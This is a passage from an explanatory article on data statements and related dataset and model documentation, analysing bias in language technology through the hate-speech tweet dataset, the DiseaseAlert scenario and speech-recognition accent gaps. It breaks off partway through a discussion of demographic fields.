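# Data statements, datasheets and model cards, and whether they can also document where a system is used

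## Why datasets and models need documents, and what application context means

Data statements, datasheets and model cards are structured documents that accompany the datasets and trained models behind AI systems. A data statement records whose speech or writing a language dataset contains, who labelled it, and why its creators chose that material. A datasheet gives the same kind of information for any type of dataset, and a model card describes what a trained model is for and how well it performs for different groups of people. Several research groups, most of them in the United States, proposed these formats between 2017 and 2019, after repeated findings that language and vision systems worked badly for some people or treated them unfairly.

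All the formats are based on the hope that people who know where a system came from can judge whether it suits the place where they want to use it. Assessing how realistic that hope is requires knowing how a dataset becomes a working system and who handles it on the way.

### From dataset to deployment

In language technology, a dataset is a collection of speech or writing, usually with labels such as transcripts, the part of speech of each word, or marks for sarcasm. A developer runs a learning algorithm on the dataset to obtain a model, which is software that can label or produce new material of a similar kind. A system, such as a voice assistant, combines one or more models with ordinary software. The last step is deployment, when an organisation uses the system on real people's words.

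*Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018), the paper that proposed data statements, is the source of the usual names for the people along this path. Speakers produce the language, in speech or writing, often without knowing that anyone will train software on it. Annotators add the labels; some are researchers with years of training, and others are crowdworkers. Curators decide what goes in by picking documents, writing search terms or choosing whom to interview, and papers discuss them less than anyone else. The developer builds the model or system, and the deployer puts it to use in a particular setting. The system then affects both the people who use it and people who don't, such as the owner of a web page that a search engine ranks too low for people to find. Bender and Friedman call this second group indirect stakeholders.

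A single company can fill most of these roles, but often the people in them don't know one another. Bender and Friedman invented a case to show how this can cause problems. A university hospital in the American Midwest builds DiseaseAlert, which scans local Twitter posts for early signs of infectious disease. It works well, the university gives the code away, and a hospital in Abuja, Nigeria, installs it to scan local posts. Doctors there start ordering unnecessary tests, and the system misses local outbreaks. After much searching, the developers find the cause in a third-party component that identifies the language of each post. Its makers had trained it on carefully edited US and UK English, so it discarded most of the relevant Abuja posts as "not English" before the rest of the system could process them.

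Nobody in the story was obviously careless. The Abuja hospital used DiseaseAlert as its makers intended, and the university helped to adapt it. Only the supplier of one component knew the fact that mattered, and that supplier had no reason to think about Abuja. Bender and Friedman argue that with a data statement for every component, the hospital's IT staff could have spotted the mismatch before installation. That seems right, provided the staff read the statements and can also describe how people in Abuja write, though the second condition is easy to overlook.

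### Three kinds of bias

The documents discussed here use "bias" in the sense that Batya Friedman and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum gave it in 1996, when they defined a computer system as biased if it discriminates against some people both systematically and unfairly. In machine learning, the word also has a technical meaning, which refers to constraints on what an algorithm can learn and does not imply unfairness. Under Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition, a random error that hurts someone is not bias, and neither is a systematic difference that leads to no unfair outcome. They sorted bias by where it comes from.

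Pre-existing bias comes from society and enters a system through, for instance, its training data. The standard example is a program that underrated Mexican restaurants. Robyn Speer had noticed the effect when analysing restaurant reviews, and reproduced it with off-the-shelf parts in ConceptNet's *How to make a racist AI without really trying* (2017). Speer used word vectors, which are lists of numbers that stand for words, computed from the contexts in which each word appears in a huge body of web text. Speer trained a classifier to tell the vectors of positive words from those of negative words, and it classified 95% of words outside its training data correctly. Speer then scored how positive whole sentences were by averaging over their words. "Let's go get Italian food" scored 2.04, the same sentence with "Chinese" 1.41, and with "Mexican" 0.39. Nobody had labelled "Mexican" as negative,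 but the word often appears in negative contexts on the web, and the vectors carried that association into the sentence's score.

Some readers objected that no serious product worked this way. Speer responded in ConceptNet's *You weren't supposed to actually implement it, Google* (2017, updated 2018) by typing the same sentences into Perspective API, a service from a Google offshoot that rates how "toxic" a comment is. Italian food scored 9% and Mexican food 29%. Speer concedes in the update that he had guessed wrongly about how the service worked, but this did not change the scores. Users of the service received only a general warning to check its results by hand. Language Log's *Annals of AI bias* reports strong food-related biases in a sentiment model that apparently dates from 2022 and that people had downloaded 3.7 million times in a month.

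Technical bias arises from design choices and technical limits that look neutral. Bender and Friedman mention the order in which a program processes data; software might, for example, assign scarce places alphabetically until none are left. Perspective API may be a real example. It gave "Hello, my name is Shaniqua" a toxicity score of 21%, compared with 4% for "Emily". Its makers told Speer that the system had no inherent bias against non-white names, and that some of these names scored higher because of how it handled words outside its vocabulary. Typical white American names were all in the vocabulary. If that explanation is correct, the way the system handled unknown words was enough to produce a racial difference in scores.

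Emergent bias appears when people use a system under conditions, or with a population, it wasn't designed for, or when those conditions change. Bender and Friedman's example is speech recognition that works better for speakers who resemble those in its training data. The usual measure is word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken. In 2020 Koenecke and colleagues found that five commercial systems had an average word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, according to *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026). The gap remained when the researchers compared identical phrases, so vocabulary could not explain it. They traced it to the part of the systems that models sound.

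Six years of larger models and more data have not closed the gap. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, tested nine recent models on recordings of Americans reading the same set of sentences, and Black speakers had the highest error rate in all nine. The most accurate model got about 8.5% of words wrong for Black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers. Error rates are far lower for everyone than in 2020, but the gap is wider in relative terms. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets of English accents. In each dataset they compared a standard accent with the accent that the systems handled worst. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points, and it shrank reliably over the years in only two of the eight datasets. *Disentangling Phonological and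 Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) treats it as an open question whether even larger models will help, or whether the errors depend on particular features of pronunciation and grammar.

Whether this failure is "emergent" is less clear than the textbook example suggests, because it depends on what the developer intended. If a company built its recogniser for speakers of mainstream US English, then using it with other speakers is a new use, and the label fits. If the company meant it for everyone in the country, the mismatch existed from the start and comes from whose speech the industry collects and tests. Metzger and colleagues lean towards the second reading. In the technical reports for the 16 systems they studied, they found that only 12 of 61 benchmark evaluations took any account of accent diversity, which they describe as an unwritten language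 policy in favour of mainstream US English. Outsiders can tell which reading is right only if the developer wrote down the intended use.

The three kinds of bias also differ in how much a description of the data helps. It helps a good deal with pre-existing bias. Bender and Friedman note that knowing the word vectors came from general web text was key to working out why reviews of Mexican restaurants were scored too negatively. It doesn't help with technical bias caused by a rule for handling unknown words, because a description of the data wouldn't include that rule. For emergent bias, it provides half of what is needed. This bias comes from a mismatch between the data and the use, so somebody has to describe the use as well.

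### What researchers left out, and where the proposals came from

Before the proposals, research papers often left out even the first half. Bender and Friedman report that in surveys of two language-technology conferences, EACL 2009 and ACL 2015, between 33% and 81% of papers did not name the language they studied, which always appeared to be English.

The upper figure comes from a blog post by Robert Munro (2015), who had crowdworkers read the roughly 300 abstracts of ACL 2015. It should be treated with caution, because a paper that doesn't name its language in the abstract may still name it later. Ducel, Fort and colleagues (2022), in *Do we Name the Languages we Study?*, counted more carefully, checking 970 papers by hand and accepting a single mention anywhere in the text. Of the papers from ACL, the field's main conference, 32% should have named their language and did not. At LREC, a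 conference devoted to language resources, the share was 8%. About a third is therefore a fairer estimate for the main conference than four fifths, though it is still surprisingly high for a field that studies language.

Bender (2011) explains why the omission matters in *On Achieving and Evaluating Language-Independence in NLP*, the survey behind the lower figure. Researchers often wrote that their methods "apply" to any language, meaning that the software could run on other data, not that it would work well. Models that predict a word from the few words before it do well on English partly because English has fairly fixed word order and few word endings. Bender also discusses a program for splitting words into their parts that was meant to be language-independent and was tested on four languages, more than was usual. It scored 79 on English and about 66 on Turkish and Finnish. If a paper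 never mentions that its results are for English, readers can't tell that such a drop is possible.

Bender and Friedman found it very rare for anyone to describe the speakers whose language made up a dataset, or to say more about its annotators than that they were experts or crowdworkers.

The groups that designed the new formats borrowed from fields that already had ways to describe a thing for people who did not make it. McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman (2024) list these sources in *Data Statements*. Data statements follow the way medical and social researchers describe their participants. For example, researchers who follow the CONSORT checklist for clinical trials, which about 70 journals had endorsed by 2017, report who was eligible to take part, so that a physician can judge whether the result applies to a particular patient. Datasheets for datasets take their name and idea from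 electronics, where a component comes with a sheet listing its specifications, limits and appropriate uses. The Dataset Nutrition Label copies the standard label on packaged food, which is short enough for a non-expert to take in. Model cards draw on TRIPOD, a set of reporting rules for medical prediction models. FactSheets, a proposal from IBM, are modelled on the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer, for example of telecoms equipment, states that its product meets a given standard.

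In each of these older practices, the maker describes the product and the reader compares that description with something they already know. The physician has examined the patient, and the engineer has the circuit diagram. It is much less clear that a hospital, a school or a benefits office knows its own circumstances in the terms needed to compare them with an AI system's data. The hospital in Abuja, for example, had probably never needed a description of the English spoken in its city.

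### Application context

The name for that other side is application context: the setting in which people use a system. It comprises

- the people whom the system affects, including those who never use it;
- the users, with their training and their reasons for consulting it;
- the workflow, meaning what happens before the system produces a result and what somebody then does with it;
- the equipment, from microphones and cameras to the network connection;
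- the institution, with its rules, staff and budget;
- the place and the time.

The other items can matter as much as the first, which gets much of the attention in discussions of bias. Ginjala and colleagues added noise and silence to their recordings and compared accents again. The model that was fairest on clean audio became less fair under moderate noise, as its error rate for Indian-accented English rose from 7.8% to 11.3% while the rate for Canadian speakers fell slightly. In a small version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, adding a stretch of silence a quarter as long as the utterance increased the ratio between the worst-served and best-served accent from about 3 to 15. The speakers and the model were the same in both conditions. A clinic with a noisy waiting room, or an office where callers pause to look for a document, could therefore have a disparity that tests on clean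 audio did not reveal.

Workflow can affect error rates more than any other factor. *Decoding disparities* (2024) tested four speech recognisers on conversations between nurses and patients during home visits. The best had an average word error rate of 59%, which rose to 86% for utterances of fewer than five words, mainly because the software credited words to the wrong speaker when the talk was fast or overlapping. Whisper had a median error rate of 84%. The Whisper models that Ginjala and colleagues tested got between 2% and 3.5% of words wrong on LibriSpeech, a standard benchmark of people reading audiobooks. The two studies scored errors slightly differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the difference in scoring is far too small to explain the gap. Transcribing a nurse and a patient who talk over each other is a different task from transcribing a volunteer reading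 a novel aloud.

A developer could have foreseen some of this, such as people interrupting each other, without visiting a patient's home. A document written at the start could therefore report tests with short utterances, background noise and a range of accents. Other facts exist only once the system is deployed, such as which nurses use the transcripts, whether anyone corrects them before they enter a patient's file, and what the agency does when the software fails for a particular patient. The developer cannot record these in advance, and they may change within a year. This raises the question of whether a document about a system's origins can also cover its use, or whether use needs a separate record and, if so, who could write it.

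## The 2018 data statement, worked through on a hate-speech dataset

Bender and Friedman published the first version of the data statement in 2018, with nine elements. They expected it to help most with emergent and pre-existing bias. They didn't say which kind of bias each element addresses, but their reasons for including the element usually make this clear.

| Element | What the writer records | Bias it helps to detect |
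|---|---|---|
| Curation rationale | Which texts the curators included, and their goals in choosing them | Pre-existing and emergent: prejudices that the selection brings in, and kinds of text that it leaves out |
| Language variety | A standard language tag, such as en-US, and a description in words, such as English as spoken in Palo Alto, California | Emergent: a different dialect at the place of use |
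| Speaker demographic | Age, gender, race or ethnicity, native language, socioeconomic status, number of speakers, any disordered speech | Emergent: groups missing from the data |
| Annotator demographic | Similar details for the people who labelled the data or wrote the labelling guidelines, and their relevant training | Pre-existing: assumptions that turn into labels |
| Speech situation | Time and place, spoken or written, scripted or spontaneous, live or delayed exchange, intended audience | Emergent: a later date or another kind of conversation |
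| Text characteristics | Genre and topic | Emergent: other subjects at the place of use |
| Recording quality | Equipment and conditions, for audio and video | Technical and emergent: poor microphones, or a noisier setting |
| Other | Anything else that matters, such as who the curators were | Depends on the entry |
| Provenance appendix | The data statements of any older datasets that went into this one | Whatever biases the older datasets carry |

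Much of this list comes from sociolinguistics, which studies how pronunciation, grammar and word choice vary with a speaker's age, class and ethnicity, and how the same person talks differently to a friend, a crowd, a child or a machine. A system trained on one variety of a language may therefore do badly on another. The list includes annotators because their backgrounds affect how they understand what they label. The curation rationale matters most when a dataset is too large to read through, since it may then be the best guide to the contents.

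Bender and Friedman proposed a long and a short form of the data statement. The long form belongs in the paper that presents a dataset and in the documentation of systems that use it. Later papers that train, tune or test a system on the dataset would include the short form, a summary of 60 to 100 words that points to the long one. This may seem redundant for a dataset that everyone in the field knows, but Bender and Friedman think researchers should consider the data afresh each time they use it. They ask researchers to check how well the data fits the task and report where the fit is poor, but they don't require a perfect fit.

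### Reading the statement for 19,000 tweets

Bender and Friedman's main example is a collection of about 19,000 tweets labeled for sexism and racism. Developers use such collections to train classifiers that flag hateful posts for removal or for a moderator to review. Waseem and Hovy described most of the collection in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?* (2016), and Zeerak Waseem added the rest in a follow-up study. Bender and Friedman wrote the data statement in 2018 from conversations with Waseem.

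*Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) describes the larger part as by far the most frequently used dataset for detecting abusive language. Because so many people used it, researchers have since worked out in detail where classifiers trained on it fail. We can therefore check how many of those failures a careful reader could have predicted from the statement.

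Under curation rationale, Bender and Friedman explain that the researchers found the tweets by searching Twitter for contentious terms. Some of the terms came from members of feminist Facebook groups, and the researchers added more after reading the results. The final list has 17 terms, including a racial slur, "islam terrorism", "gamergate" and "MKR", the hashtag of the Australian cooking contest *My Kitchen Rules*. The researchers also collected the timelines of some users who posted these terms often.

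A classifier can learn only the kinds of hatred that these searches found. None of the 17 terms concerns gay or disabled people, so a developer should expect it to miss much of the abuse aimed at them. The searches also made hatred look common. Waseem and Hovy labelled 32% of their tweets sexist or racist, whereas *NaijaHate* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024) found hate speech in 0.16% of a random sample of 30,000 Nigerian tweets. Hate speech is harder to detect when it is rare. Tonneau and colleagues compared classifiers by average precision, which measures how well they rank hateful tweets above the rest. The classifiers averaged 74% on held-out tweets from a curated collection and 21% on the random sample. The second figure is uncertain because the random sample contained only 49 hateful tweets, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. If a data statement says that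 curators searched for hateful terms, readers should distrust a score measured on the same collection.

The entry on language variety lists mainstream Australian and US English, and adds that no information is available on which other varieties the tweets contain. A developer therefore has no evidence that a classifier trained on them can handle African-American English, for example. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) reports that classifiers trained on each of five sets of Twitter data, including both parts of this one, tended to label tweets in African-American English as abusive at substantially higher rates than tweets in Standard American English. The language entry gives reason to expect trouble with this dialect, but it doesn't show whether a classifier would flag too many such tweets or too few.

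The speaker entry is the least helpful, although nothing in it is false. Nobody asked the account holders about themselves, so the curators estimated from general facts about Twitter and their own impressions that most were white, that they included both younger and older adults, and that most spoke English natively. The tweets come from more than 1,500 accounts, but a few of these wrote most of the racist and sexist ones. Waseem and Hovy had reported in their own paper that nine users sent all 1,972 racist tweets, and Wiegand and colleagues found that a single account had written 99% of them. Two accounts had written more than 70% of the sexist tweets. A classifier can do well on such data by learning to recognise the style and favourite subjects of three people.

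Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, measured how much this mattered. They took two published classifiers with F1 scores above 90%. F1 combines the share of flagged tweets that really are hateful with the share of hateful tweets that the classifier finds. The scores fell below 80% when they corrected errors in how the original studies had set up their tests, and below 44% when they then tested the classifiers on users absent from the training data. They complain that the dataset's description did not make the concentration of authors evident. That is a little unfair to the 2016 paper, which mentions the nine users, but the criticism does apply to the data statement. The remark about prolific users' timelines might have made a very alert reader suspicious, but the schema includes the number of speakers and not how much each one contributed.

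The statement is much more detailed about annotators. The labels came from 1,065 crowdworkers, mostly from Europe and the Americas, about whom nothing more is known, and 16 experts. Waseem recruited the experts for their understanding of intersectional feminism because he wanted to know whether this changes the labels. Thirteen of the experts were women, and eleven gave their ethnicity as white European. Only one had English as a native language, alongside Danish. A developer could infer that these experts would be good at recognising sexism but less reliable on English slang, or on slurs that members of a group use among themselves. None of the experts gave their ethnicity as Black, which is another reason to worry about African-American English.

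The entry omits Waseem and Hovy, who labelled all 16,914 tweets in the larger part of the dataset themselves and then asked a 25-year-old gender studies student to review the labels. Agreement was high, at 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but 85% of the disagreements concerned sexism. For example, the researchers had labelled a complaint about "horrible #lemontarts" on *My Kitchen Rules* as sexist, and the reviewer disagreed. What a classifier learns to label as sexist would therefore depend on whose labels the researchers kept.

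The next two entries, speech situation and text characteristics, are the most useful for predicting errors. The tweets date from April 2013 to December 2015, when a tweet could have at most 140 characters, so they are a poor guide to later slang or longer posts. About 23% are reactions to *My Kitchen Rules*, many of them probably written while the show was on. The racist tweets are mostly about Islam, while the sexist ones are mostly about the show or come from people who make a sexist remark while denying that they are sexist. A developer could guess from this that a classifier trained on them will treat certain subjects as signs of hatred. Waseem and Hovy's own classifier did this. Its clues to sexism included "kat", the name of a contestant, and its strongest clues to racism were fragments of the words "Islam" and "Muslim", so it would be a bad choice for a mosque's online forum.

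Wiegand and colleagues tested the same weakness with a different subject. They trained a classifier on the larger part of the collection and ran it on 500 random tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive, though at most 5% were. Many of the sexist tweets in the training data were about women as football commentators, so "commentator" and "football" were among the words most strongly associated with abuse. The data statement doesn't mention football. A reader could have predicted this kind of failure, but somebody had to count which words went with which label to find that football would cause it. The count is quick, and Wiegand and colleagues recommend it as a routine check.

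Recording quality and the provenance appendix don't apply, because the tweets are text and don't come from an older dataset. "Other" is also marked as not applicable, although Bender and Friedman suggest using it to describe the curators. That description would have been useful here, because the curators chose some of the search terms by intuition.

The short form keeps the size, the main regions, the deliberate search for hate speech and a summary of who the annotators were. It omits the cooking show, the focus on Islam, the dates and the number of accounts. Someone who read only the short form could have foreseen the inflated scores, but would have had little chance of foreseeing the trouble with particular subjects.

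### Gaps in the record

Several entries in the hate-speech statement mostly record that information is missing. Bender and Friedman rightly argue that these gaps are worth writing down. Readers tend to assume that "English" includes their dialect if a paper doesn't mention dialect, but when the entry reads "not available", they know that nobody has checked and that they can only find out by testing on their own examples. Without information on the speakers' gender or class, nobody can split the test results by these groups, so a developer cannot use this dataset to claim that a classifier treats them equally.

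An estimate needs more caution than an admitted gap because readers can easily mistake it for a finding. The remark that most speakers were probably white is an estimate. Bender and Friedman label it as an impression, but such labels tend to get lost when others summarise a document.

Their second example has fewer gaps, because the researchers met the speakers. *Voices from the Rwanda Tribunal* is a set of 49 video interviews, recorded in 2008, with staff of the international criminal court for the Rwandan genocide. The data statement gives the interviewees' nationalities and roles, from prosecutor to prison warden, and notes that they spoke in offices with some background noise. Forty-four spoke English and five spoke French through an interpreter. Their native languages are unknown, as is everything about the first transcribers except that they worked for an outside company. A developer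 could infer that speech recognition trained on these interviews would suit professionals giving considered answers in a fairly quiet room. It would be a poor choice for most people in Rwanda, since the only Kinyarwanda the statement mentions is an untranscribed 38 seconds at the end of one interview.

### DiseaseAlert and what the deployer has to know

In both examples the reader starts from the data and works out where a system might fail. The DiseaseAlert scenario, in which a language identifier discards most of the relevant tweets from Abuja, starts instead with a hospital that already has a place in mind. In this account, the hospital lacks only a record of where the identifier's training data came from. Bender and Friedman expect its IT staff to read that record, see that the data is unlike their local tweets, and ask for a replacement or retraining before the system goes into use.

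The scenario has a factual basis. Jurgens, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky (2017), in *Incorporating Dialectal Variability for Socially Equitable Language Identification*, collected 984,000 tweets with health-related words from major cities in 25 countries. Almost all were in English. Two widely used language identifiers recognised fewer of them as English the poorer and less developed the country was. Jurgens and colleagues then trained their own identifier on more varied text, which improved recognition of Nigerian English tweets by 23.9%, so the older tools had missed roughly a fifth to a quarter of what the new one found. This loss is serious but much smaller than in the scenario, where most of the tweets disappear. It would also be harder to notice, so a hospital with the real problem would have needed a warning even more.

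A data statement might have given that warning, depending on the reader. One of the two older identifiers was trained on news, European legislation, web pages and Wikipedia. Someone who reads tweets from Abuja every day would find that list alarming, because the language they see is often far less formal than legislation. One Nigerian example in the study begins "R u a wizard or wat gan sef". Other readers may think the list shows broad coverage.

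The IT staff would need to know that the system contains a language identifier and that it runs before everything else. They might at least learn that the component exists from a complete set of data statements. They would also need a description of how people in Abuja write on Twitter, which no supplier can give them. Tonneau and colleagues found that, in Nigeria as a whole, 77% of tweets are in English, 7% are in Nigerian Pidgin (a creole based on English), and about 1% each are in Hausa and Yoruba. Nigerian annotators got these figures by looking at just 500 random tweets, which a hospital could also do.

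But a hospital that wrote down only "mostly English" would find an excellent match with an identifier trained on English. To notice the mismatch, the staff would have to record that the English is Nigerian and informal, and they would probably do so only if they already suspected that this could cause trouble. Some mismatches can be spotted only by someone who knows both places. Tonneau and colleagues found that a hate-speech classifier trained on US posts gave very high scores to tweets containing a Hausa phrase for "How are you?", because one word in it looks like an American slur against Jews. An American developer who doesn't know the greeting would not foresee this error, nor would a Hausa speaker in Abuja who doesn't know the slur.

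The staff would then have to judge which differences matter, and comparing two descriptions can mislead them. Tonneau and colleagues trained a range of language models on the same Nigerian hate-speech labels. One that had previously learned from Nigerian Pidgin news reached an average precision of 19% on the random sample. A model that had learned from English tweets in general did about as well as one adapted to Nigerian Twitter, which reached 34%. A deployer who chose by country would have picked the Pidgin model over the general one and done worse, probably because tweets from anywhere are more like Nigerian tweets than news reports are. In *A Dataset and Classifier for Recognizing Social Media English* (2017), a language identifier improved when it took account of how several US ethnic groups write on Twitter. The improvement extended to English messages from people outside the United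 States, which no one could have predicted by comparing demographic entries.

So the argument holds in part. The record of origin would have helped the hospital, because without it the staff could only have found the fault by testing the system or waiting for it to go wrong. But to use the record "unaided", they would also have needed a good description of their own setting and some experience of how language software fails, and the scenario assumes they have both.

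Nobody in the scenario writes down the local description. The data statement has no entry for it, and only the people who work at the hospital have that knowledge. The statement's nine elements could serve as headings for such a description. Bender and Friedman want statements for test data as well as training data, so a hospital that collected its own test set of Abuja tweets would have reason to fill them in. The completed statement would cover the language, but not how physicians respond to an alert, how many tests the laboratory can process, or whether the people who fall ill are the people who tweet.

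It would also soon become inaccurate. The Nigerian government banned Twitter from June 2021 to January 2022, after the company deleted a tweet by the president. A system like DiseaseAlert would have lost much of its input for those seven months, however well its makers had documented the training data.

### Cost, privacy and evidence

Bender and Friedman estimate that a data statement takes no more than two to three hours to write once the information is at hand. They base this on their own two examples, which were favourable because Friedman had worked on the Rwanda interviews and Waseem was available to answer questions about the tweets. Gathering the information takes extra time, which increases with the number of speakers and annotators. Asking people for personal details may also require an ethics review that the project could otherwise have avoided, though Bender and Friedman consider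 such a review valuable in itself. Reading the statements takes time too, since a careful deployer has to study one for every component. They expect this to take far less time than repairing a system already in use, which is probably true when there is a fault to find.

Privacy is a harder problem, because the details that help readers judge a dataset can also identify the people in it. In the hate-speech statement, one of the 16 expert annotators was South Asian and one was a native speaker of Swedish, and anyone who knew the group could probably name them. Bender and Friedman recommend asking speakers and annotators for permission, and giving ranges instead of exact values where a group is small. Neither remedy helps much with tweets that researchers collected without contacting the people who wrote them.

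Arango and colleagues ran into the same conflict when they asked the creators of two other hate-speech datasets which tweets came from the same user. One team supplied the information, but the other refused, citing European data protection law and arguing that hate-speech detection should focus on language and not on users. Yet a count of tweets per account, without names, would have exposed the main weakness of Waseem and Hovy's data. Publishing such totals could resolve some conflicts over privacy, if the people who write the documents know which totals matter.

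Companies may have other reasons for not describing their data, and Bender and Friedman mention fear of bad publicity. They advise people to use only systems whose data they can find out about, which is hard for a hospital with few alternatives. The makers of Perspective API, which rates how toxic a comment is, have not published its training data.

Bender and Friedman say they could not demonstrate the benefits of data statements in advance, because the effects would appear only as people used them. Instead of running an experiment, they wrote scenarios, a technique from value sensitive design, which is an approach to technology that considers everyone it might affect. DiseaseAlert is one of these scenarios. In another, research funders compare all existing data statements with surveys of the world's languages, find out which varieties lack data and fund new datasets. A third explores how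 compulsory statements might backfire. They describe the scenarios as plausible, but explicitly not as predictions. They also call data statements an infrastructure that makes it possible to deal with bias, and compare them to accessible office technology, which removes an obstacle for disabled people but doesn't ensure that anyone hires them.

Their caution about the effects on a whole field is reasonable. The claim about the hospital is narrower and would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could give two groups of IT staff the documentation of a real system, include data statements for only one group, and count how many people in each notice that the system doesn't suit their local tweets. The 2018 paper reports no such trial.

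## How data statements were revised and how they are filled in

Bender and Friedman wrote the first two data statements themselves, so in May 2020 they asked other researchers to try. They and Angelina McMillan-Major, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, had planned a workshop at a conference on language resources. When the conference was cancelled because of the pandemic, they held the workshop over Zoom, for two hours a day on three days. McMillan-Major and colleagues report that 38 practitioners from 16 countries took part and brought 29 datasets, ranging from Twitter posts to biomedical texts and proverbs. Just over half of the datasets were in some variety of English, and the others were in languages such as Basque, Javanese and Yoruba.

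Participants drafted their data statements through interviews in small groups. In each group, someone who knew a dataset acted as its author, and someone else went through the 2018 elements as a list of questions, asking for more detail when an answer was vague. Participants finished their drafts between sessions and then reviewed one another's. The organisers concluded that an outsider's questions bring out information at a useful level of detail, and they still recommend the method. It probably works because people who have spent a year on a dataset stop noticing what a stranger would need to know.

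However, the workshop tested only the writing of data statements. Nearly all the participants built language datasets, and none had to use another participant's statement to choose a system for a hospital. McMillan-Major and colleagues acknowledge this and list groups they had yet to involve, including the IT staff who select systems, the doctors and judges who use the output, and the people whom the output affects. They also leave open how well non-technical readers understand data statements and what evidence there is that the statements reduce bias.

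### Version 2

The team released version 2 in 2021, adding seven elements to the original nine and merging speech situation with text characteristics, for a total of 15. Version 3 followed in 2024 with two more elements.

| New element | Version | What the writer records |
|---|---|---|
| Header | 2 | Names and roles of the curators and of the statement's authors; version numbers |
| Executive summary | 2 | A short description that other papers can reuse |
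| Preprocessing and data formatting | 2 | Changes to the raw data, such as removing names or standardising spelling |
| Limitations | 2 | Problems that the creators did not fully solve, and their effect on the data |
| Metadata | 2 | Links to the labelling guidelines and to measures of agreement between annotators |
| Disclosures and ethical review | 2 | Funding, conflicts of interest, consent, ethics approval |
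| Glossary | 2 | Technical or unfamiliar terms |
| Distribution | 3 | Who can obtain the data, and under what licence and conditions |
| Maintenance | 3 | Who hosts and corrects the data, and how long they may keep it |

Participants proposed five of the seven additions in version 2. The organisers added the other two, the header and the summary, after reading the drafts. Curation rationale had been the first element in 2018, and people had crammed a general introduction to their dataset into it. People with translated texts also had trouble, because the form assumed one language and they needed to describe two.

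The "recording quality" element changed most. Bender and Friedman had meant it for microphones and cameras, but participants used it for any technical fault during data collection. Some described software that corrects scanned text, others unreliable access to a website's data or links that no longer worked. The organisers accepted this use and renamed the element "capture quality". It now also covers technical bias in written data, which the 2018 version largely missed. Finally, the organisers compared their draft with datasheets and, as a result, expanded five descriptions but added no elements.

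The new version would have closed some of the gaps for the hate-speech tweets. The header would have named the curators, and the limitations element would have been an obvious place to mention the cooking show. But even in version 3, the guidance on speakers does not cover how much each speaker contributed, so a writer who followed it closely could still leave out that a few accounts wrote most of the hateful tweets.

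### Version 3 and planning a dataset

McMillan-Major and Bender (2024), in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*, want researchers to start a data statement before they collect any data. They worded the questions to fit both planned and finished datasets. For example, the creators first list what went wrong in similar datasets under limitations, so they can try to avoid it, and they decide whom to hire under annotator demographic.

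Drafting the statement early may be the most useful change in either revision. None of the 16 expert annotators of the hate-speech tweets gave their ethnicity as Black, and a statement written afterwards can only record that. If the curators had drafted that entry before choosing annotators, they could have looked for others.

The new version grew out of McMillan-Major's (2023) dissertation, *Language Dataset Documentation Design*, about what Deaf and Indigenous communities expect of researchers. McMillan-Major collected 35 ethics guidelines, licences and archive policies from around the world and labelled each sentence with the principle it expressed, such as reciprocity or self-determination. In documents about signed languages, the most common principle was diligence, which includes requiring researchers to know the sign language they study. The policies of language archives had no sentences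 about collaborating with communities. These counts are rough, because when Bender independently labelled four of the documents, her labels and McMillan-Major's agreed at only 0.37 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The grounding in these communities therefore consists mainly of reading what they had published, along with discussions with five scholars. A study with the communities themselves was still a proposal at the end of the dissertation. Even so, the reading led to changes that a workshop of software researchers might not have suggested:

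- "Speakers" became "language users", so that the term includes people who sign.
- Researchers often blur faces to protect privacy, but in a signed language this can remove part of what a person is saying. McMillan-Major and Bender suggest restricting access to the videos instead.
- Some guidelines warn that a community may take offence if one member stands out as its representative. Writers should therefore ask contributors how they want to be acknowledged, and not assume that everyone wants to be a co-author.
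- Under distribution, creators consider which uses to forbid as well as which to allow. One suggested model is a licence from Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand.
- Under maintenance, creators should set up a way for people to have their data removed.

### The setting of use, and other kinds of data

None of the 17 elements covers the place where somebody will use a system, though three come close. The curation rationale includes the dataset's intended purpose, the limitations element can include warnings to future users, and the distribution element sets out permitted uses. All three record what the dataset's creators intended or will allow, and none has a place to describe, for example, a clinic's patients, its microphones or what its nurses do with a transcript.

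McMillan-Major and Bender list a mismatch between training data and the place of deployment among the harms that data statements should reduce. They justify six of the elements as helping readers judge whether the data suit a particular use. But they leave readers to describe that use themselves, as Bender and Friedman did in 2018.

Adding such a description would extend the format to new subject matter. McMillan-Major and colleagues tried something similar as a thought experiment. Each picked a kind of data other than language: images for detecting motion, sensor readings for self-driving cars, and electrical signals for connecting brains to machines. They went through the 15 elements of version 2 and agreed that 11 would carry over with little or no change. The four that would not were language varieties, speaker demographic, annotator demographic, and the merged element on speech situation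 and text characteristics.

They take this as a sign that the format is a good starting point for other fields. But the 11 elements that carried over are mostly things any careful archive would record, such as version numbers, funding and known faults. The four that did not carry over describe people and circumstances, which a reader needs to know about to spot emergent bias. It is a little surprising that annotator demographic is among these four, since people label images too, and their backgrounds can affect what they see. Anyone who wants to document a new kind of data, or a setting of use, would have to write the part about people and circumstances from scratch.

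### Filling in the demographic fields

Many language datasets come from the web, where curators can ask their annotators about themselves but usually can't ask the people who wrote the posts. For example, Kumar, Nandi and colleagues (2021), in *The ComMA Dataset V0.2*, labelled 15,000 comments in Meitei, Bangla, Hindi and Indian English for aggression and prejudice. They argue that annotators' political and social positions affect the labels, and they describe the annotators in a data statement attached to the paper. They found the comments by searching YouTube, Twitter and Telegram for controversial subjects, with terms such as "feminism" and "BJP" (India's ruling party), and such searches don't provide the commenters' ages or castes.

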